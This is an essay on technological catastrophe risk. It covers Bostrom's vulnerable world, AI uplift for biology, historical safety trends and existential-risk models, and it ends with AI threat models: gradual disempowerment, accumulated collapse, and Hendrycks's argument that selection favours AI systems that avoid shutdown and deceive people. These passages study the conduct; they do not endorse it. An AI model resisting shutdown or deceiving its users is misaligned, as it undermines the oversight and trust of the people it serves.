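Nobody knew in 1933 that bombs would be hard to make. Bostrom infers that civilisation was lucky, and may not be lucky next time. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

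- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law in secret.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means at least 15 per cent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is far short of extinction. Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

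| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from doing enormous damage | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times more severe than the real one |
| 0 | Careful people use a technology without knowing that it is deadly | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

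The forest kingdoms show how rivalry can produce types 2a and 2b, while Joy was mainly worried about type 1. Scientists do make large errors, which makes type 0 less fanciful than it sounds. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, they calculated a yield of 6 megatons. The bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react.

Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. The thousands of balls drawn so far without a black one are less reassuring than an optimist might think. If someone starts out treating every proportion of black balls as equally likely and then sees a long run without one, they should still expect only about a 50 per cent chance of getting through a second run of the same length. A better objection is that some inventions protect against others, which the simple urn model leaves out.

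### A million people and one in a million

The danger of type 1 grows with the number of people who could act. If $E$ people can each cause a catastrophe and each has a yearly chance $P$ of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them acts in a given year is

$$1-(1-P)^E$$

If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one of them acts that year is about 63 per cent. It is below 100 per cent because in some years two or more people act and in others nobody does.

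| People able to act | Yearly chance for each | Chance that someone acts in a year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 180,000 | 1 in a million | 16% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10% |

The physician Sotos proposed this model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He counted nearly 180,000 people who had each published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and used this as a rough measure of how many might be able to use a future civilisation-ending method. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, its median lifespan would be 3.8 years, compared with 251 years for 2,755 people.

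These results are hypothetical because they assume that such a method already exists. Publishing five articles does not give anyone the means to end civilisation, and Sotos says that $E$ should include only people who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it. The one-in-a-million chance is also an assumption. The model does show how little it helps that nearly everyone is decent, since one person among a million using the technology in a given year would be enough to end civilisation.

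Bostrom explains why reducing the number of malicious people would also help less than one might expect. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. Suppose the number needed could lie anywhere between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then prevents devastation only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is $\log_{10} 2 / 4$, or about 7.5 per cent, and Bostrom suggests 5 or 10 per cent.

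### Can AI turn a novice into a virologist?

Many researchers worry that AI will enable more people to make biological weapons, and two studies from February 2026 reached seemingly opposite results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert results. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

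In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

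In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the central series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

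Good answers from the models therefore did not readily lead to good laboratory work. Part of biology is tacit knowledge, learned by doing, and the models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences. The result supports the optimists, but the AI models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may give better help. The internet group's result is also somewhat worrying, since about one novice in 17 across both groups finished the central tasks in eight weeks with no teacher. However, the novices had a fully equipped laboratory, which most would-be terrorists lack.

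### Rare attacks and better defences

Far fewer people have attempted mass murder with disease than could have. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo in 1993 but harmed nobody, because it used a strain meant for vaccines. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, but he died before he could stand trial.

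These cases suggest that skill and the wish to kill rarely go together, but they do not show that the risk per person is negligible. Suppose that 20,000 people had Ivins's level of skill throughout the past 50 years. That would be a million person-years, so one attack in that time would match the assumed rate of one in a million. The true number of skilled people is unknown, and whoever posted the letters was not trying to end civilisation, so the rate of attempts to do that would be lower. Attacks may therefore have been rare in large part because few people were capable of them, and Joy and Bostrom expect that number to grow.

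States have also held back. Joy's best example is the American decision, announced by President Nixon in 1969, to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Officials realised that the weapons would be hard to develop but easy for others to copy. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. Kaczynski would expect rivals to cheat in this way, but the programme brought no lasting advantage, and the United States outlasted the Soviet Union. His second proposition gives no reason to expect either outcome.

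Defences improve along with weapons, but Joy argued that defences against the new technologies would come too late or be as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. CrowdStrike's faulty update was a small example of a defence doing harm. Vaccines are a much better defence than he allowed for. An American company began testing one against Covid-19 about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and several countries were vaccinating people before the end of 2020. Even so, the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. A more lethal virus that spread as quickly could do most of its damage before a vaccine was available.

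Sotos's model includes defence, since a good enough defence reduces the number of people able to end civilisation. He thinks defence usually lags behind attack. Defence against disease doesn't have to lag, because people can install better ventilation and air filtration before an attack, and these work against airborne germs that nobody has yet identified.

### A remedy Kaczynski would have hated

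Bostrom thinks that if the world is vulnerable, only two measures would protect it against most black balls. One is policing that stops almost every attempt at mass destruction, and the other is global governance strong enough to make states comply. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers investigate. He calculates that it would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

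He does not recommend building it. He warns that such a system could keep a tyranny in power, and that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against the reasons against them.

Techno-skeptics therefore disagree about what they are trying to save. For Kaczynski, a world where software watches people's hands would clearly be one in which the industrial system survives and people lose their autonomy. Ellul's warning about police records would apply to it even more strongly. Joy recognized that his own proposal to give up the most dangerous research would require checking that nobody was doing it secretly, which would reduce people's privacy and freedom of action. Bostrom regards the overall effect of technology so far as overwhelmingly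 positive and thinks that stopping its development altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe.

The dangers of worldwide surveillance and of going without it are hard to compare. Suppose that the yearly chance of devastation is 1 per cent, and that surveillance would cut it to 0.1 per cent but add a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a permanent tyranny. Over a century, surveillance would lower the chance of devastation from about 63 to 10 per cent but raise the chance of tyranny from zero to about 39 per cent. Survivors might rebuild after devastation, but a permanent tyranny would by definition never end. With these figures, someone who cares most about the distant future could reasonably refuse the surveillance, while someone who cares most about people alive today might accept it.

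Societies can avoid some of this choice by watching particular materials more closely than they watch people. Bostrom suggests that a few monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own machine, and certain laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. These rules would affect thousands of scientists and leave almost everyone else alone. They would work only against foreseen dangers that depend on something scarce enough to control, and he warns that their protection might be temporary.

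## Does the historical record show that technology makes people safer?

Bostrom worries that some future invention will destroy civilisation, but he thinks technology has done far more good than harm so far. People have lived longer and more safely as technology advanced, so technology optimists think anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why the trend should reverse.

### Longer lives and fewer famines

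Average life expectancy at birth rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, and it increased for adults as well as children. The UN (2025) reports that Covid-19 cut life expectancy by almost two years, but Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows* reports that it had recovered by 2023.

Children have gained the most safety. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) collects estimates from societies as different as ancient Rome, medieval Japan and imperial China, and in nearly all of them about half of children died before adulthood. The average for 17 hunter-gatherer societies was 49 per cent, so the way of life Kaczynski admired was no safer for children. In 1950 one child in four died before adulthood, and today about one in 25 does. Sharrow, Hug and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Levels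 & Trends in Child Mortality* that deaths before the age of five fell from 93.5 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 37.4 in 2024.

Extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day, has fallen about as sharply. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that around 60 per cent of people were extremely poor in 1950 and about 10 per cent are now, although the early figures depend on strong assumptions about how much the poor benefited from economic growth.

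The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts famines that killed more than 100,000 people. They caused about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Average annual deaths fell from 1.3 million to about 170,000, even though the population was much larger. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) suggests how technology helped by comparing two famines in northern China brought on by similar weather. The famine in the 1870s killed 9 to 13 million people, while the one in the 1920s killed about half a million, partly because better transport let relief arrive quickly.

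Natural disasters killed more than 500,000 people a year on average in the 1920s and 45,000 a year in the 2010s, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. Our World in Data's *Natural Disasters* attributes the decline to early warnings, stronger infrastructure, more productive farming and coordinated responses. Disasters have not necessarily become rarer or weaker.

### How much of this is due to technology?

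Governments, doctors and aid workers also contributed, but knowledge and equipment must account for much of the improvement. Life expectancy in Nigeria, among the lowest in the world, was about 54 in 2023. In the United States in 1900 it was 47, although Americans were rich by the standards of the time. Nigerians have measles and polio vaccines, antibiotics and oral rehydration salts, which nobody could buy in 1900.

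Progress has slowed, however. Sharrow and colleagues find that under-five mortality fell by 3.9 per cent a year between 2000 and 2015 but by only 1.5 per cent a year afterwards. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people live in extreme poverty, and that their share of the world's population has not changed since 2019. Mahler calculates that this share would rise to about 15 per cent by 2050 if every country stayed on its present path. These figures give techno-skeptics little support, because Mahler links the stagnation to war, corruption and bad economic management, and because the countries where it is worst have too little modern medicine and industry.

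Famine gives techno-skeptics a better case. The deadliest famine in the record killed about 30 million people in China between 1959 and 1961, while the government was trying to industrialise rapidly. The World Peace Foundation finds that new famines have remained almost as frequent as before, and that deaths have recently risen again. A modern state can use better transport to take grain from hungry people as well as to bring it to them.

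The disaster figures also leave out many deaths. EM-DAT (2026), the international database behind many of them, excludes biological hazards, so the roughly 15 million deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021 do not appear in its totals. It also misses most deaths from heat. SpaceDaily cites an estimate of 546,000 heat-related deaths a year in 2012–2021, up 63 per cent since the 1990s. Population growth, ageing and the warming caused by industry each explain part of that increase.

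None of this comes close to cancelling the gains in life expectancy, a measure that already includes deaths from Covid-19, heat and famine. Moen's complaint that Kaczynski hardly counted technology's benefits looks even stronger given these figures.

### Simon's bet

The economist Julian Simon expected such gains to continue. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) he argued that a shortage raises prices, which rewards anyone who finds more of the material, uses less of it or invents a substitute. He thought that people usually end up better off than if the shortage had never occurred, and that a larger population helps because it includes more inventors.

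His best-known opponent was the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted a bet with Simon. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

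Simon was partly lucky. In 2010, Katherine Kiel and colleagues tested other starting years and found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets on the same metals since 1900. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy later compared the prices with wages instead of general inflation, and by that measure Simon would have won most of the bets. Metals have often become more expensive relative to other goods while taking fewer hours of work to buy.

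Neither result is much evidence about catastrophe. Simon's mechanism works only if a price rises as the problem gets worse, and the danger of nuclear war or an engineered disease has no such price. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide. He refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself. He would have done well on life expectancy, but carbon dioxide kept rising, and the market did little to stop it because most polluters paid nothing for the damage.

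### Soluble problems

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues more generally that people can bring about any physical change the laws of physics allow, once they have the right knowledge. He concludes that problems are inevitable but soluble. A society that stops learning is not safe, because it will eventually meet a problem it cannot solve. People without telescopes and rockets, for example, could do nothing about an approaching asteroid.

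Deutsch has a good answer to the claim that disaster is unavoidable in principle, but a soluble problem can still kill people before they solve it. Antibiotics cure plague, for example, but Europeans didn't have them in 1348. Deutsch accepts that nothing guarantees success. He also thinks nobody can predict what people will discover, which makes confident optimism and confident pessimism equally hard to defend.

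The psychologist Steven Pinker relies more on evidence, reporting in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that over the twentieth century Americans became 92 per cent less likely to die in a fire and 95 per cent less likely to die at work. He attributes such gains to science and to institutions that correct mistakes, and does not consider progress automatic. He also doubts that many people have both the wish and the skill to cause mass destruction. In 2017 he bet against the astronomer Martin Rees, who expected bioterrorism or a laboratory error to cause a million casualties in an event beginning by the end of 2020. Covid-19 has made the bet hard to settle, because nobody has established whether the virus escaped from a laboratory.

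Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, has far fewer doubts. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He lists existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposes, and calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen is right that delay can kill people. Almost five million children under five died in 2024, so if an invention would save a tenth of them, nearly 500,000 more children would die for each year it was delayed. But anyone who counts those deaths must also count the people a rushed invention might kill, and Andreessen barely discusses them in the manifesto.

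Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, takes a more guarded position in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he began publishing in instalments in 2024. He accepts that progress creates dangers and treats safety as a part of progress that people have to work for. The record fits his view better than Andreessen's. Fewer people die in storms because governments built warning systems and shelters, and some of those systems came only after terrible losses.

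### Past panics

Optimists also point to warnings that did not come true. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some genetic engineering at Harvard and MIT for several months. Six years later, diabetics could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, opponents sued because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

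But it is as easy to list warnings that people should have heeded as it is to list false alarms. Doctors warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would poison the public, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms for the European Environment Agency in 2013 and judged that only four really were false alarms. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. The agency favours precaution, so a sceptical reader might want to check the classifications, but the count would have to be badly wrong to support the claim that such warnings are usually unfounded.

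Some warnings also look false because people acted on them. Programmers spent years before 2000 correcting how software handled dates, and little went wrong on 1 January. It is hard to know how much would have failed if they had ignored the problem.

Past panics are therefore a reason to examine each new warning, and to distrust any that don't explain how the harm would happen. These panics are especially poor evidence about human extinction, because nobody would be alive to remember a correct prediction of it.

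### From averages to catastrophe

We can learn little about very rare events from average death rates. Port-au-Prince, Haiti, had gone 240 years without a destructive earthquake when one struck in January 2010 and killed, by most estimates, more than 100,000 people. EM-DAT's *2024 Disasters in Numbers* records 16,753 deaths from natural disasters worldwide that year, against an annual average of 65,566 over the previous two decades, mainly because 2024 had no mass disaster. A typical year looks much safer than the average because a few terrible years account for most of the deaths.

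Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without a global catastrophe. Suppose that the yearly risk $p$ was the same throughout and that each year was independent of the others. The chance of 80 years without a catastrophe is then $(1-p)^{80}$. To find the highest risk that is compatible with the record at the 95 per cent level, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{80}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/80} \approx 0.037$$

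A risk of up to about 3.7 per cent a year therefore passes the test. The table shows what different risks would mean.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The calculation gives an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. It rules out the most pessimistic estimates, since a risk of 10 per cent a year would almost certainly have produced a catastrophe by now. But 80 years without a catastrophe are only about twice as likely with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as with one of 1 per cent, so the record is weak evidence for either rate over the other. The risk has probably also changed, because the number of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, while more countries now have them.

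### Looking back on a past we survived

People can only study their history if their civilisation has survived. If half of 2,000 civilisations face a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and the other half face 3.7 per cent, about 923 of the lower-risk civilisations and 50 of the higher-risk ones will still exist after 80 years. Historians in every surviving civilisation will find no extinction in their past, including those in the 50 that were very lucky to survive.

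Philosophers disagree about what the historians should conclude. Some say that a record without catastrophe is no evidence of safety, because any observer would find one. Others, including Teruji Thomas, argue that survival is still evidence of safety. About 95 per cent of the surviving civilisations are of the safer kind, so a historian who knew only that her own had survived should think it was probably one of them.

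The problem matters much less for disasters that leave many people alive. A nuclear war that killed a billion people in the 1980s would have left several billion to record it, so the absence of such a war is evidence about how likely one was, as the 80-year calculation assumes. This reasoning does not apply to forecasts about extinction, because no one would be left to record it.

### Natural and man-made risk

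The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that technology now causes almost all the existential risk people face. Humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for some 200,000 years. From that record, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They found that survivorship bias was unlikely to change the result much. No similar record exists for nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

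Ord gave rough estimates for the next hundred years and warned that each could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with human ones | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including some not listed here | 1 in 6 |

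The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such estimates are much too high. In his writing on biological risk, he points out that an engineered disease could end humanity only if it spread before anyone noticed, killed almost everyone it infected, defeated public health measures and reached people on remote islands. Very few groups have ever wanted to kill everybody, and those that came closest had little skill in biology.

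Thorstad also found that high estimates of risk can weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk in every century is $r$, humanity can expect to survive $(1-r)/r$ more centuries, which is five with Ord's figure of one in six. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the number only to six. Protecting humanity now is worth vastly more than that one extra century only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. Ord expects it to fall, but Thorstad considers the reasons for expecting this weak.

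Thorstad's doubts about the numbers are reasonable, because Ord's largest figures concern events that have never happened. The comparison with natural risk is more robust, because even if Ord overestimated the total risk a hundredfold, the correct figure would be 1 in 600, about 17 times the natural risk.

### Can richer societies buy safety?

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give a reason why risk might fall, in *Existential Risk and Growth*. As people get richer, they gain less from another increase in consumption and have more to lose by dying. They should therefore become willing to give up more consumption for safety. In one version of the model, the yearly risk is

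$$\delta = \bar{\delta}A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of technology, and $x$ is the share of possible consumption that people do not give up for safety. The constant $\bar{\delta}$ sets the starting risk, $\alpha$ measures how fast risk rises with technology, and $\beta$ measures how well giving up consumption reduces it. The table uses invented figures, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$.

| Technology | Share of consumption kept | Actual consumption | Yearly risk compared with the start |
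|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 8% | 8 | 0.64 |

Risk rises while people are too poor to care much about it, then falls. In the last row, people give up 92 per cent of what they could consume and are still eight times as rich as at the start.

This makes a case for faster growth. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year and lasts a century, the chance of a catastrophe is about 39 per cent. Passing through it in 50 years reduces the chance to about 22 per cent. But the benefit disappears if each dangerous invention carries a one-time risk when it arrives, as in Bostrom's urn, because faster growth only brings the same risks sooner. Faster growth increases the risk if it leaves less time for testing.

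The result also requires $\beta$ to be larger than $\alpha$. If technology adds danger faster than sacrifice can remove it, people cannot make themselves safe without falling below their original standard of living. The model further assumes that a society can choose the best policy and carry it out. Rival states might not, for the same reason they are slow to cut carbon emissions. Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that policy failures can reverse their conclusion.

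Charles Jones of Stanford asked when people should accept a risk of extinction in return for growth. He wrote *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) about AI, but the reasoning applies to any technology that offers both. In his simplest model it is worth continuing as long as

$$\frac{g}{\delta} > v(c)$$

where $g$ is the growth rate the technology provides, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones takes $v$ to be about 6 for Americans today. A technology that brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk gives a ratio of 10, so they should start using it. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, and they should stop when $v$ reaches 10.

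Jones finds that how long people should keep using the technology depends almost entirely on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 55 times as rich. If each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. Jones also finds that people would accept much more risk if the technology let them live longer, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more years of life.

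The simple model gives no weight to generations who would never be born, and anyone who cares about them should accept less risk. Neither model can show how dangerous development is, because economists have to assume a level of danger to use either one.

### What would cancel the gains

The historical record refutes the claim that industrial development has so far hurt people's chances of survival more than it has helped them. It also refutes confident predictions that technology would have caused mass starvation by now, and it makes a very high yearly risk of catastrophe hard to believe. It doesn't refute Kaczynski's complaint about autonomy, because people can live to old age with little control over their lives.

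The historical record is much weaker evidence against a small risk of an enormous disaster. If children still died at the 1990 rate, about 7.3 million more would die each year. A yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1,100 would cause the same number of deaths on average, because extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people. To rule out a constant risk of that size at the 95 per cent confidence level, humanity would have to survive about 3,400 years of exposure to it.

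## What does the argument add to the debate about advanced AI?

All the gains in the historical record came while people still did nearly all of society's thinking. Near the end of his 1995 manifesto, Kaczynski asked what would happen if machines could think better than people. Joy quoted part of the passage in his 2000 essay, which brought it to many technologists who would never have read the manifesto.

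### Kaczynski on intelligent machines

In paragraphs 171 to 178, Kaczynski considered what would happen if industrial society survived and computer scientists built machines that could do everything better than people. Either the machines would make their own decisions, or people would keep control of them.

He thought people might "drift into a position of such dependence" on machines that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. He did not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. As society grew more complex and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions that kept the system running would be too complex for anyone to make unaided, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

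If people kept control, Kaczynski expected a tiny elite to hold it, and that elite would no longer need anyone else to work. A ruthless elite might kill everybody else, while a more humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A kind-hearted elite would feed people, give them hobbies and "treat" anyone who was dissatisfied. He compared people in that position to domestic animals.

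Kaczynski's account of dependence gives no reason to expect the machines' decisions to turn out badly. People hand over decisions because the results are better, and he wrote that nobody could guess how such machines would behave. If the results stayed good, people would lose little besides their autonomy. His account of the elite does give a reason to expect harm, because rulers who don't need workers have less incentive to treat them well. He gave this idea only a few lines, but thirty years later a group of AI researchers built a theory on a similar one.

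### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without them. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the paper suggests that the systems' need for people may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The disempowerment it describes requires no sudden leap in AI and no plot by AI systems.

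#### The economy

Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Café customers can afford coffee mostly because somebody pays them to work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs the machines could not do. If AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be few such jobs left.

Competition would then push firms to replace people. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that let AI make faster decisions. Employers and students might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make people easier to replace.

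Workers could lose influence even while they grew richer. If wages fell from 60 to 6 per cent of national income while the economy grew twentyfold, total wages would still double. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

One objection is that people own the machines, so the income that workers lose would go to owners who still have human wants. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. But the aristocrats lost power to other people. For humanity to lose control of the economy, the owners would also have to let AI make most of their decisions, or the law would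 have to let AI systems own property. Otherwise the economy would still serve people, but only a few of them, as in Kaczynski's story about the elite.

#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as competing for people to adopt them and pass them on. This dependence on people has limited how much harm an idea can do, because an ideology that destroys its followers soon has no one left to spread it. If AI systems come to write, recommend and even consume much of our culture, a destructive idea could spread without human followers.

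Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text became training data for later models. Even models from other companies would then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But this is weak evidence for a culture that doesn't need people, because people did most of the spreading.

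#### The state

Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government could safely ignore its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people much. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers, but Norway still needs its citizens to staff its army, courts and hospitals.

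#### Why one system may not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. A government that protected people from harmful AI-made culture would gain power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more control over the government would help less if AI had already shaped their beliefs. Companies that profit from automation could also spend their money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

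Pensioners are a good test of this reasoning. Most no longer work, and many live largely on public money, yet because pensioners vote in large numbers, politicians in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Votes can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners have working children, and most workers expect to draw a pension themselves one day. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people as well if almost no one's work were needed.

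### A slow build-up to collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different gradual route to catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she argues that smaller harms could accumulate and weaken society until a shock it would otherwise have survived caused a collapse with no recovery. Most writers on existential risk from AI have imagined a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control.

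She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

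Kasirzadeh's hypothesis resembles the ending in which Kaczynski's industrial system breaks down, whereas gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues, resembles the one in which it survives. The two hypotheses therefore need different evidence. An economy that ran perfectly without people would support gradual disempowerment but count against Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

The weakest part of her scenario is the claim that society would never recover. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing the rapid global disruption caused by Covid-19. But the world recovered from Covid-19 fairly quickly. Close connections help explain how a disaster could spread everywhere, but not why survivors would be unable to rebuild.

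Her account is more convincing as a warning about how harms combine. A country can ration electricity and food much more easily when people trust the authorities than when half the population thinks the blackout is a hoax.

### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies evolutionary theory to AI systems. Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more copies than others. He argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep the versions that win customers or battles.

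Hendrycks expects this competition to favour systems that gain influence, avoid being shut down and deceive people when doing so benefits them. A company might prefer an honest assistant, but if a slightly dishonest one made more sales, the company that used it would grow faster. Each generation of AI could therefore become a little more selfish without anyone wanting that.

The selection mechanism is similar to the one in Kaczynski's seven propositions, but it applies better to AI than to rival states. States rarely collapse, while developers can test thousands of versions of an AI system and discard most of them within weeks.

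The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection among AI systems is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Breeders chose which descendants of wolves reproduced, and so produced dogs that obey people. Developers can likewise select for honesty and obedience. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision could become very dangerous.

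Breeders do not always choose well, though. They gave pugs flat faces because buyers liked the look, and many pugs struggle to breathe. Developers could similarly select AI systems that please their users while harming them, and there is now some evidence that this can happen.

### What people hand over now

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude over eight days in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models rate the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

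The researchers looked for conversations with an AI that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. They counted a lost skill as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

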